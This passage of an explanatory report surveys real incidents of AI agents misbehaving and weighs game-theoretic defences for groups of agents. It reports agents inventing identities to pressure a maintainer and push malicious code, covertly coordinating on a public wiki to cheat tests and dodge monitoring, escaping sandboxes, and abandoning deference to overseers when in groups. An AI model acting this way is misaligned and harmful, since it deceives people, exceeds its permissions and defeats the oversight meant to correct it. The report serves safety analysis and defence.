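Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People mostly stepped in to approve the next stage. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. But Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

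Splitting up the work helped the attackers hide its purpose, and running many agents let them pursue several targets at once. It is less clear how much they gained from the agents cooperating, rather than from having many of them. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which a coordinated group of agents found about as many software weaknesses as separate agents that processed the same amount of text. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where working in parallel lets an attacker do more before the defenders respond. Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude, so we can't tell from its report how much they relied on other tools.

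### A test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving a system it was using to test agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, covers 122 runs of the test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

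Most of the trouble came from one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. One of these invented people endorsed the code while posing as an independent reviewer, according to the technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment, but AISI found no real-world harm.

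AISI's account attributes the pressure on the maintainer to a single agent with false identities, though Anderson describes it as agents coordinating. The coordination was more modest: an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI does not say that the attack on the software project depended on this help, so the coordination looks incidental to the most serious attempt.

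In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without breaking its limits, much as OpenAI's agents were stuck on impossible tasks. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and is unsure whether the agents knew the people were real.

Willison finds it unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets. Those conditions are a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from public versions of these models, but they do not explain why an agent offered to work with others, because the missing filters were not designed to prevent that.

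### Message boards on other people's websites

In September 2026, independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had also used DseWiki, a public German programming wiki, as a message board. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agents shared ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests and avoid human monitoring.

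According to Willison's timeline, agents began posting on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. From 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages, they made backup copies. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

The researchers found that visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the wiki before the activity stopped, and inferred that OpenAI staff had shut the agents down. If so, some people at OpenAI knew agents were using a message board several days before the company's security staff found the one in the package store.

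The list of affected websites soon grew. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents leaving each other links on a teacher's chemistry wiki and exchanging more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, many of them about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also found other people's access keys online and used them to download FBI crime statistics. The keys let them get around a limit on automated requests, but the statistics were public. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* compares the messages to spam rather than hacking.

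On the wiki, communication between agents was the main problem. It burdened a volunteer moderator, and sharing answers made OpenAI's tests less useful. The FBI downloads are different because a single agent could find and use an exposed key by itself.

These cases make it less likely that the coordination before the Hugging Face attack was peculiar to one test. The researchers believe a separate group of agents was responsible for them, because OpenAI had allowed these agents to use the web, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had to break out of a sandbox. But both groups came from the same company and may have had similar training, so the cases are weaker evidence about other companies' agents.

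### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Three days after the launch, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists what they could reach:

- login keys for 1.5 million agents, which would let an outsider take over any account
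- about 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some containing keys to other services
- existing posts, which an outsider could edit.

Moltbook closed the gaps a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. This was an ordinary security failure that involved no cooperation between agents. The founder had used AI to write the whole site, which lacked a standard database setting that limits what each visitor can see. Agents did increase the potential damage, because an attacker who edited a popular post could have shown a prompt injection to thousands of them. Wiz changed a post to prove this was possible, but did not report that anyone had used the flaw to attack agents.

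The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI model, so a person could post as one.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how much of the activity was human. Moltbook's agents normally wake up on a schedule, so Li reasoned that steady posting suggests an agent acting alone, while irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting it. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

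**coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap**

For example, gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a score of about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3, although both average four hours. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral episodes on the platform and found that none had clearly started with an autonomous agent.

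However, irregular timing is weak evidence that a human runs an account. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts acted at irregular intervals that were far too short for a person, typically less than four minutes.

Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that their owners were paying attention, but not that the owners were deciding what to post. Two other possible signs of human involvement, the content of the posts and the owners' profiles, did not match the timing results.

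The true human share is therefore uncertain, but people clearly had a large influence. Li found that four accounts, apparently working together, wrote 32% of all comments before Moltbook intervened. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs and posting rules, so an agent that posts without prompting may still be doing what a person wanted. It also found that people bypassed the platform's checks to run spam and prompt injection campaigns. In those campaigns, as in the GTG-1002 case, people used agents for their own aims.

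### Incidents with only one agent

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own test records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Claude was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In one case, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

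Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and concluded that each incident involved a single agent that did not try to coordinate with others. In one incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, which shared its name with the fictional target. The agents had no contact with each other, so this was a correlated failure rather than cooperation.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into an unnamed organisation after Irregular, the testing company also involved in Anthropic's incidents, left internet access open, according to Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Meta refers to "one of our models" and doesn't mention cooperation between agents. Meta has said much less than Anthropic, so its account is weaker evidence that only one agent took part.

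### The cases compared

In the table, coordination is "necessary" if the harm probably would not have happened without several agents working together, and "incidental" if they cooperated but one agent could have caused the same harm.

| Case and date | Source | Who directed the agents | Who was harmed | Role of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, detected September 2025 | Anthropic | Human attackers | A handful of the roughly 30 targets | Probably necessary for the scale, but unclear for any single break-in |
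| Moltbook database, January–February 2026 | Wiz | About 17,000 owners | Owners whose keys, emails and messages were open to outsiders | None |
| DseWiki, May–July 2026 | Nolan | OpenAI set the tasks, but nobody is known to have ordered the messages | The wiki's moderator, and OpenAI through spoiled tests | Necessary |
| At least 12 other websites, mainly May–July 2026 | Nolan | As for DseWiki | Website operators and owners of exposed keys | Necessary for the message boards, but not for using the keys |
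| AISI's test, 25–28 July 2026 | AISI | AISI set the task, but did not order the attacks | No real-world harm found, though agents targeted real people | Incidental |
| Anthropic's four incidents, from January 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic set the tasks | Several outside organisations | None |
| Meta's incident, disclosed August 2026 | Senator Blunt Rochester's office | Meta and its testing company | One unnamed organisation | None reported |

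The Anthropic and Meta incidents show that a single agent can break into a company. Coordination made the clearest difference on the wiki, where the known harm was fairly minor. The Hugging Face attack is unusual among these cases because agents both organised themselves without being asked and did serious damage.

### Why these reports give no reliable rate

The rate of incidents per test depends heavily on which tests are included. Anthropic's first three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. The total was then seven runs, or about one in 69 million, so the apparent rate fell almost 3,000-fold even though Anthropic knew of more incidents.

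In AISI's test, by contrast, agents took unauthorised action in 8% of runs. AISI had chosen unusually permissive conditions, and the runs were not independent because some agents used what others had left behind. None of these figures measures how often agents coordinate, because the reports do not give the number of runs in which agents could have reached each other.

Companies also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search overlooked the January case, and the earliest incident in its July report went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from Representative Casar's office. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins either. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, so a company with no reported incidents may not have checked.

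Companies that find an incident may not publish it. OpenAI confirmed the wiki case only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. According to CTech, OpenAI acknowledged that companies need to be more transparent but noted that no established standard exists for what to disclose. Nolan reports that no US law required disclosure. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but the European Commission would not say when it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki.

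METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more can look worse than one that publishes less, so these counts don't measure how often each company's agents misbehave.

Public trackers add errors of their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-written summaries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the wiki case to spring 2024, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. Both years are wrong. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the case with the Hugging Face attack, so anyone counting entries would count the wiki case three times.

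Even accurate reports count in different units. AISI's case could count as one incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, but the agents chose their own names, and one agent could have used several.

Sorting incidents by cause is also difficult because companies' explanations can change. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a problem with its models' behaviour, since Claude had said it believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to dismiss strong evidence that the systems were real, and that Mythos 5 often continued its attack even when researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence.

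## What does game theory advise a defender to do?

A company can't use incident reports to estimate how likely its own agents are to fail, but it still has to decide which agents to watch, how much to spend on protection, and how many agents must agree before the group acts. Game theorists and computer scientists studied decisions like these long before language-model agents existed. Their models produce precise recommendations, but these depend on assumptions that AI agents can violate.

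### One reviewer, two agents

Suppose a company has one agent that makes payments and another that books meeting rooms, and a reviewer who can watch only one of them each day. An attacker who takes over an unwatched agent gains 8 from the payment agent or 4 from the booking agent, at the company's expense. Attacking the watched agent gains nothing.

If the reviewer always watches the payment agent, an attacker who notices will attack the booking agent and gain 4. The company does better if the reviewer chooses at random which agent to watch. If the reviewer watches the payment agent with probability p, the attacker can expect 8(1 − p) from attacking the payment agent and 4p from attacking the booking agent. The attacker will pick the larger amount, so the company should make the two equal, which happens when p is two thirds.

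| Chance of watching the payment agent | Attacker's gain from the payment agent | Attacker's gain from the booking agent | What the company concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 8/3 | 8/3 | 8/3, or about 2.67 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Never | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The exact probability matters, because tossing a coin each morning is no better than always watching the payment agent. The choice also has to be unpredictable. A fixed rota of two days on payments and one on bookings has the right proportions, but an attacker who learns the rota can strike the unwatched agent every time.

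This is a *security game*, in which a defender with limited resources commits to a plan and an attacker observes the plan before choosing a target. The attacker may know the probability of each defensive choice, but not which one the defender has made today. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Los Angeles airport, the US air marshals and the US Coast Guard have used such models to plan patrols, and that the models have saved the US government over $100 million.

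Kim and colleagues propose three uses in AI safety:

- **Checking training data.** Companies train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and an attacker can corrupt some of these ratings. An auditor who can recheck only a few should choose them partly at random.
- **Testing models.** A company has to divide its reviewers among fields such as coding, where errors may be common, and medicine, where they may be rarer but do more harm.
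- **Assigning models to tasks.** A company has to decide which jobs get its most reliable and expensive models. The "attacker" here can simply be bad luck.

These are proposals, and the paper does not test any of them.

### Why the payoffs matter so much

An airport can list its terminals and estimate the damage an attack on each would do. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder for AI, because tasks are open-ended, failures can be subtle or delayed, and some failures appear only when models interact. The payoffs can also shift quickly as models and attackers change. A company that tests models has to allow for rare disasters as well as average errors. Human and AI reviewers also miss different things.

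A bad estimate sometimes does little harm. Suppose the booking agent is really worth 5 to the attacker, but the reviewer keeps watching the payment agent two thirds of the time. The attacker switches to the booking agent and gains 3.33, only slightly more than the 3.08 it could get against the best plan.

The error can do far more damage when the two sides value the targets differently. Suppose the attacker still values the agents at 8 and 4, but the company would lose only 2 from a successful attack on the payment agent, because its bank refunds most fraud. It would lose 10 from one on the booking agent, whose calendar reveals a secret merger. The company now wants the attacker to choose the payment agent. If the reviewer watches that agent 66% of the time, the attacker still slightly prefers it, and the company loses 0.68 on average. At 67%, the attacker prefers the booking agent, and the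 company loses 6.7 on average. Setting the rate this close to the switching point is dangerous if the company is guessing what the attacker wants.

Kim and colleagues also admit that attackers will rarely know the whole plan. They assume full knowledge to be cautious, since a plan that works against a well-informed attacker should usually work against a less informed one. But the guard may itself become a target, as OpenAI's grader did.

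The basic model also assumes that the attacker chooses one target, but a large group of agents can attack them all. If an attacker hits both agents on the same day, a defender who always watches the payment agent loses 4. A defender who randomly watches it two thirds of the time loses 4 on those days and 8 on the others, or 5.33 on average, so randomizing is now worse than always watching the payment agent.

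Finally, security games usually assume that what an attacker gains from a target depends only on that target and whether someone is guarding it. That assumption fails if the booking agent can ask the payment agent to pay a bill. Taking over the booking agent might then be worth 8, as much as taking over the payment agent. If so, the reviewer should divide the time equally between them, and the company would lose 4 on average. A defender therefore has to value an agent by its own permissions and by what it can get other agents to do.

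### When protection depends on a neighbour

An owner may protect its own agent well and still suffer because a business partner protected its agent poorly. In 2003, the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal introduced the *interdependent security* model of this problem. Airlines face it too when they accept transferred luggage that another airline should have screened.

Suppose two companies' agents work together. An outsider has a 20% chance of directly compromising each agent, unless its owner pays 18 for protection that prevents this. An unprotected agent also has a 20% chance of infecting its neighbour. The neighbour's own protection does not stop this, because the harmful message comes from a trusted partner. An owner whose agent is compromised either way loses 100. The table shows one owner's expected cost.

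| | Neighbour protects | Neighbour does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner protects** | 18 | 18 + 20 = 38 |
| **Owner does not protect** | 20 | 36 |

The figure of 36 comes from the chance of escaping both dangers, which is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, leaving a 36% chance of a loss. If the neighbour protects its agent, the owner should do the same, since 18 is less than 20. If the neighbour does not, the owner should save its money, since 36 is less than 38. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one in which both owners protect their agents and pay 18 each, and one in which neither does and each loses 36 on average.

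Protection saves an owner 20 if the neighbour is also protected but only 16 if not, because an unprotected neighbour may infect the agent anyway. An owner that is unsure about its neighbour should pay for protection only if it thinks the neighbour is at least 50% likely to pay too. A trustworthy certificate that an agent is protected could move both owners to the better equilibrium, where both pay, without lowering the price of protection.

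In a larger group, with the same risk from each unprotected neighbour, protection saves 20 × 0.8^k when k neighbours are unprotected. With nine unprotected neighbours, it saves only 2.7. If protection costs 18, one unprotected member makes it a bad purchase for everyone else, because it then saves them only 16. The equilibrium in which everyone buys protection may therefore be hard to maintain in a market that admits any agent.

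### Liability and minimum standards

The law could make owners pay for infections that their agents cause. Protecting an agent would then be cheaper whatever the neighbour did. An owner that protected its agent would pay 18 either way, because the neighbour would have to compensate it for any infection. An owner that did not would pay 40 if its neighbour were protected, half for its own losses and half for the neighbour's. If neither were protected, each would still pay 36, because the compensation they owed each other would cancel out.

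This requires victims to find out whose agent infected theirs. Suppose they can prove it and collect the money in a share r of cases. Protecting next to an unprotected neighbour then costs 38 − 20r, which is less than the 36 it costs to stay unprotected if r exceeds 10%, so even patchy enforcement could be enough in this example. But if protection costs 25 instead of 18, r has to exceed 45%. That rate would be difficult to reach when owners cannot pool their agents' logs, and impossible against an owner who uses a false name and abandons it when asked to pay.

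With a minimum standard, no one has to trace each infection. If protection costs 18, requiring both owners to buy it cuts each owner's cost from 36 to 18, and neither gains by dropping it later. If protection costs 25, both owners still benefit from the rule, paying 25 instead of 36, but each could save 5 by secretly dropping its own protection while the other kept paying. This is the same temptation as in the polling game, so someone would have to inspect them.

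The trap disappears if the protection also stops infections from other agents. An owner would then pay 18 with protection and at least 20 without it, and so would buy it whatever the neighbour did. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a short warning about self-spreading ideas, which is closer to this kind of protection. Standards and liability matter more for measures that keep outsiders out but leave an agent trusting its partners.

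The model also treats an attack as equally likely whatever the owners do. A real attacker may respond to one owner's protection by concentrating on the other, which raises the risk of infection for both. Nobody has reliable figures to replace the model's 20% chances.

### How many faulty agents can a group survive?

A defender can also accept that some agents will fail and design the group so that the rest still agree on what to do. The hardest failures to handle are Byzantine faults, in which an agent can do anything, including telling different agents different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and the commander or some of the lieutenants may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander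 sent.

Three members cannot manage this if one may be a traitor. Suppose agent C tells agents A and B whether to release a software update. A hears "release" from C, but B reports that C said "wait". Either B is lying or C gave them different orders, and A cannot tell which. A must release the update if C is honest, so it has to release it in both cases. By the same reasoning, an honest B that hears "wait" from C must wait, whatever A reports. A traitorous C can therefore make A release the update while B waits.

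Lamport and colleagues extend this result to larger groups. If some method let 3f members withstand f traitors, three agents could use it by each playing the part of f members. One traitor among the three would control only f members, so the method would work, which contradicts the result for three. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f traitors.

A group of four can reach agreement despite one traitor. C sends its order to A, B and D, those three tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority. If D is the traitor, A and B each have two honest reports of C's order, which outvote D's report. If C is the traitor and sends different orders, the other three report honestly to each other, so they all see the same list and reach the same decision.

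With ten members, three of them traitors, the paper's basic method needs 3,609 messages to reach agreement on one order: 9 in the first round, 72 in the second, 504 in the third and 3,024 in the fourth.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the 3f + 1 requirement, so Lamport and colleagues' method works for any number of traitors. If C signs two different orders, A and B can compare them and know that C is the traitor. Some of the agents attacking Hugging Face began signing their messages, so agents can adopt signing without being told to.

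Signatures do not stop one party from controlling several members. Without signatures, a group of ten is guaranteed to reach agreement only if it has at most three traitors, so an attacker with four false names can break that guarantee. With signatures, the honest members would still agree on what everyone had said, but the attacker would have four of the ten votes in any majority decision.

### Ten copies are not ten witnesses

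The 3f + 1 rule limits how many members can fail but doesn't account for the probability of exceeding that limit. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of failing. The rule tolerates three failures. If failures are independent, more than three agents fail about 0.1% of the time. If the agents are copies that always fail together, this happens 5% of the time.

Partial independence does not help much. Suppose half of each agent's risk comes from a shared flaw that makes all ten fail at once, and the other half is independent of the other agents. More than three agents then fail about 2.5% of the time, almost always because of the shared flaw.

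For this reason, Anderson recommends that companies monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. The calculation supports this only to the extent that models from different families fail independently, and models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses.

### Honest agents that cannot agree

Lamport and colleagues assume that every loyal member follows the method exactly, but language-model agents may not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any number. They exchanged proposals and explanations for up to 50 rounds, and the game ended early if two thirds voted to stop. A run counted as a success only if every honest agent held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

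Without any traitors, the groups succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Groups using Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for groups using the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% compared with 33.3%). Most failures were timeouts, in which the agents did not agree in time. Adding traitors made groups fail more often but rarely led them to a wrong number.

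Warning agents about traitors also hurt groups that had none. Qwen3-14B's success rate was 75.4% when the instructions didn't mention traitors and 59.1% when they said traitors might be present. A company that warns its agents about each other may therefore get a group that cannot make decisions. Both models are small, and stronger ones may find the task easy.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tries to fix the problem with a standard method from older networks. Before each agent makes a new proposal, ordinary software removes the f lowest and f highest numbers that the agent has received, where f is the maximum number of possible traitors. Suppose seven agents propose 3, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24 and 50, and up to two may be traitors. The software deletes 3, 19, 24 and 50, so the agents see only 20, 21 and 22, which are much easier to agree on.

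The researchers tested this with varying numbers of traitors alongside 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. In one set of tests, the filter allowed for six traitors when there were actually none, two or four.

| Traitors | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the difference is large, and in theory, agreement is possible in all three cases. The filter helped even when every agent was honest, and it did not need to be given the exact number of traitors. In other tests, it kept working with more traitors than the 3f + 1 rule allows. The rule is meant to hold against the cleverest possible traitor, so this result does not contradict it. The traitors here pushed towards very high or very low numbers, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas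 warn that a subtler traitor could stay within the honest range.

A filter that removes the highest and lowest values can't be applied to plans or advice. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) adapts the method to written answers by having each agent judge how far to trust the answers it receives, filter them and then revise its own. But a model then has to decide which messages to believe, which the simple filter avoided. Any filter that removes unusual views can also discard a warning from the one agent that has noticed a real problem.

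### Coalitions and faults together

In the generals' problem, members are either loyal or treacherous, but an agent may also follow the rules only while it benefits from doing so. If following the rules is a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by breaking them alone, but a pair, like the two rivals in the stall auction, may still gain by breaking them together.

In 2006, Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern proposed a stronger equilibrium that deals with both problems. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, explains its two requirements:

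- It is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k players can gain by changing strategy together.
- It is *t-immune* if the players who keep to their strategies lose nothing when up to t others do something else, for whatever reason.

An equilibrium with both properties is called (k, t)-robust. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust, so it guarantees nothing about coalitions of two or a single faulty player.

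Halpern illustrates the difference between resilience and immunity with a group at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size can gain by leaving, so the equilibrium in which everyone stays is as resilient as possible. But if one confused member walks out, everyone else drops from 2 to 0, so the equilibrium is not even 1-immune.

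The two companies are in the same position when both protect their agents. They cannot gain by dropping protection, alone or together, but if one drops it by mistake, the other's expected cost rises from 18 to 38. The polling game has the opposite weakness. When both agents poll fast, neither is harmed if the other slows down, but both can gain by slowing down together. A defender who checks only for a Nash equilibrium would miss both weaknesses.

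Many games have no such robust equilibrium, but adding a trusted mediator can create one. The generals' problem, for example, becomes trivial if the commander can give the order to a mediator who passes it on to everyone. A company that runs all its own agents can provide the mediator itself, but agents with different owners may have nobody they all trust.

The members of a group can sometimes replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. Halpern reports that this works whenever the group has more than 3k + 3t members, where k is the size of the coalition it must withstand and t is the number of faulty members, even if the members do not know each other's payoffs. A group therefore needs at least ten members to withstand a coalition of two and one faulty member. If the members have a reliable system for checking signatures, and nobody has enough computing power to break it,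 four members are enough to get very close to the same result.

All of these guarantees require the defender to choose k and t in advance. That may be reasonable when the members are separate companies with different interests, but it is much harder when they are copies that respond to the same situation in the same way. Most of the agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a rule that tolerates misbehavior by up to a third of the members would not have contained them.

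### Agents that defer to people only when alone

Safety measures often rely on *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to ask a person before acting and to let that person stop it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that corrigible agents can stop being corrigible when they have to take each other into account.

The starting point is an earlier result about a single agent that can act, wait for a person's decision or switch itself off. If the agent is unsure whether its action would help, it has a good reason to wait, because the person will usually approve a helpful action and stop a harmful one. It has less reason to wait if it is confident in its own judgement or thinks the person often makes mistakes.

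In an early version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which two countries' agents have both detected a cyber threat. Each cell of the payoff table lists the payoff of the country whose agent chooses the row, followed by that of the country whose agent chooses the column.

| | B waits | B acts |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 4 |
| **A acts** | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B has switched itself off, A gets 5 from waiting and 4 from acting, so A would defer to its government when alone. A would also wait if it expected B to wait. But if it expected B to act, A would act too, because it would get 3 from acting and 2 from waiting. Both waiting and both acting are Nash equilibria, as with the companies deciding on protection. If neither agent switches off, A should wait as long as it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will wait, so believable reassurance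 from B would help.

Reassurance does not help in the published paper's main example. Two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same company. Each expects its own campaign to do 0.48 of good and the other's to do 0.48 of harm. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their combined effect is 40% of the first campaign's effect plus 60% of the second's. A manager can approve or stop any campaign whose agent waits, and usually but not always makes the better choice. The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1 first.

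| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If one agent has switched off, the other prefers to wait, which gives it 0.49 rather than 0.48. But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to act, which gives it 0.41 rather than 0.39, because waiting risks the manager running only the other campaign. Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 acts too, because acting gives it 0.10 and waiting gives it 0.03. Both agents acting is the only equilibrium in which neither chooses at random, and each expects less from it than if both had waited.

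The margins are small because each agent was already close to acting alone. In this setting, an agent on its own defers only if it expects a benefit or harm of no more than 0.5, and these agents expect 0.48. But Agrawal and colleagues report finding similar failures with many other ways of combining the two effects.

The paper also proves that if the campaigns' effects simply add up, agents that would defer alone will also defer together. But suppose that running both campaigns brings an extra benefit of 0.15. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign now expects to add 0.55 once the other is running, so it would act without asking. The company could reduce this interaction by giving the campaigns separate budgets and audiences. It could also make a launch technically impossible without the manager's approval.

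The model has only two agents and one overseer, and the agents decide at the same time without communicating. Communication could help them agree to wait, or let them mislead each other. The model also assumes that agents calculate their choices carefully, so it shows that deference can fail in a group but not how often this would happen with language models.

### Teams that behave worse than one agent

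An experiment with language models found a similar gap without any of this strategic reasoning. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared one Claude agent with a team of Claude agents on 12 tasks in which an unethical choice could improve business results. Ten tasks were based on conduct that US regulators had penalised and involved writing a consulting proposal. The other two involved writing software. In one, the software recommended news, and misinformation attracted more views than real news. In the other, it decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

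With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals and lower on ethics. For the consulting tasks, an AI grader judged ethics by Anthropic's published principles for Claude. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them found the same pattern, giving single agents an average of 0.72 out of 1 and teams 0.38. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in the grader's scores.

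Dividing up the work seems to have been one cause. A single agent had to consider the whole problem, including its ethics, whereas a team member who was asked for a financial forecast usually just produced one. Other agents objected, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. When team members reviewed each other's code, they often ran the existing tests and approved it without looking for conflicts. In one run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced news algorithm approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

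These teams had no traitors, so calculating how many faulty members they could tolerate would not have revealed the problem. The agents with concerns were in effect outliers, and the team filtered them out. Changing the team's size and structure made little difference across 90 versions of the consultancy.

Changing the model made a large difference on some tasks. The table shows how much lower the teams scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

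| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, single agents and teams improved by the same amount with Opus 4.5. Better training of individual agents can therefore close the gap between them on one task and leave it unchanged on another, and testing only single agents would not show which had happened.

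The gap also varied between companies' models. It was large for Anthropic's Sonnet 4, but the researchers found no consistent gap for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. That is not necessarily reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that set profit against ethics, so their results do not show how large the gap would be in ordinary work.

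## Which protections have been tried, and what do they cost?

The owner of a group of agents can try to protect it by changing the agents' instructions, how they divide work, the proof of identity they demand from each other, or the rewards they get for cooperating. Researchers have tested some of these measures on language models, mostly in small simulations. Few studies have measured both what a protection prevents and what drawbacks it has.

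### Making agents warier

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured how well protections worked and how they affected cooperation between agents. They simulated a chemistry lab where seven agents had different jobs, and sent one agent a message designed to make the group wreck the lab. They never sent it to the manager or to the agent that controlled the robot, so the message normally had to spread before it could do damage. They tested five OpenAI models from 2024, with 36 runs for each combination of model and protection. They separately gave agents strange but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

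Some of the protections were written instructions. Others were false memories, which the researchers call vaccines. Each was an invented episode, placed at the start of an agent's history, in which the agent had safely handled a different harmful request.

| Protection | Lab survived the attack | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Instruction to beware of suspicious messages | 87% | 52% |
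| Instruction to beware and to stop such messages spreading | 88% | 61% |
| False memory of refusing | 83% | 88% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90% | 88% |

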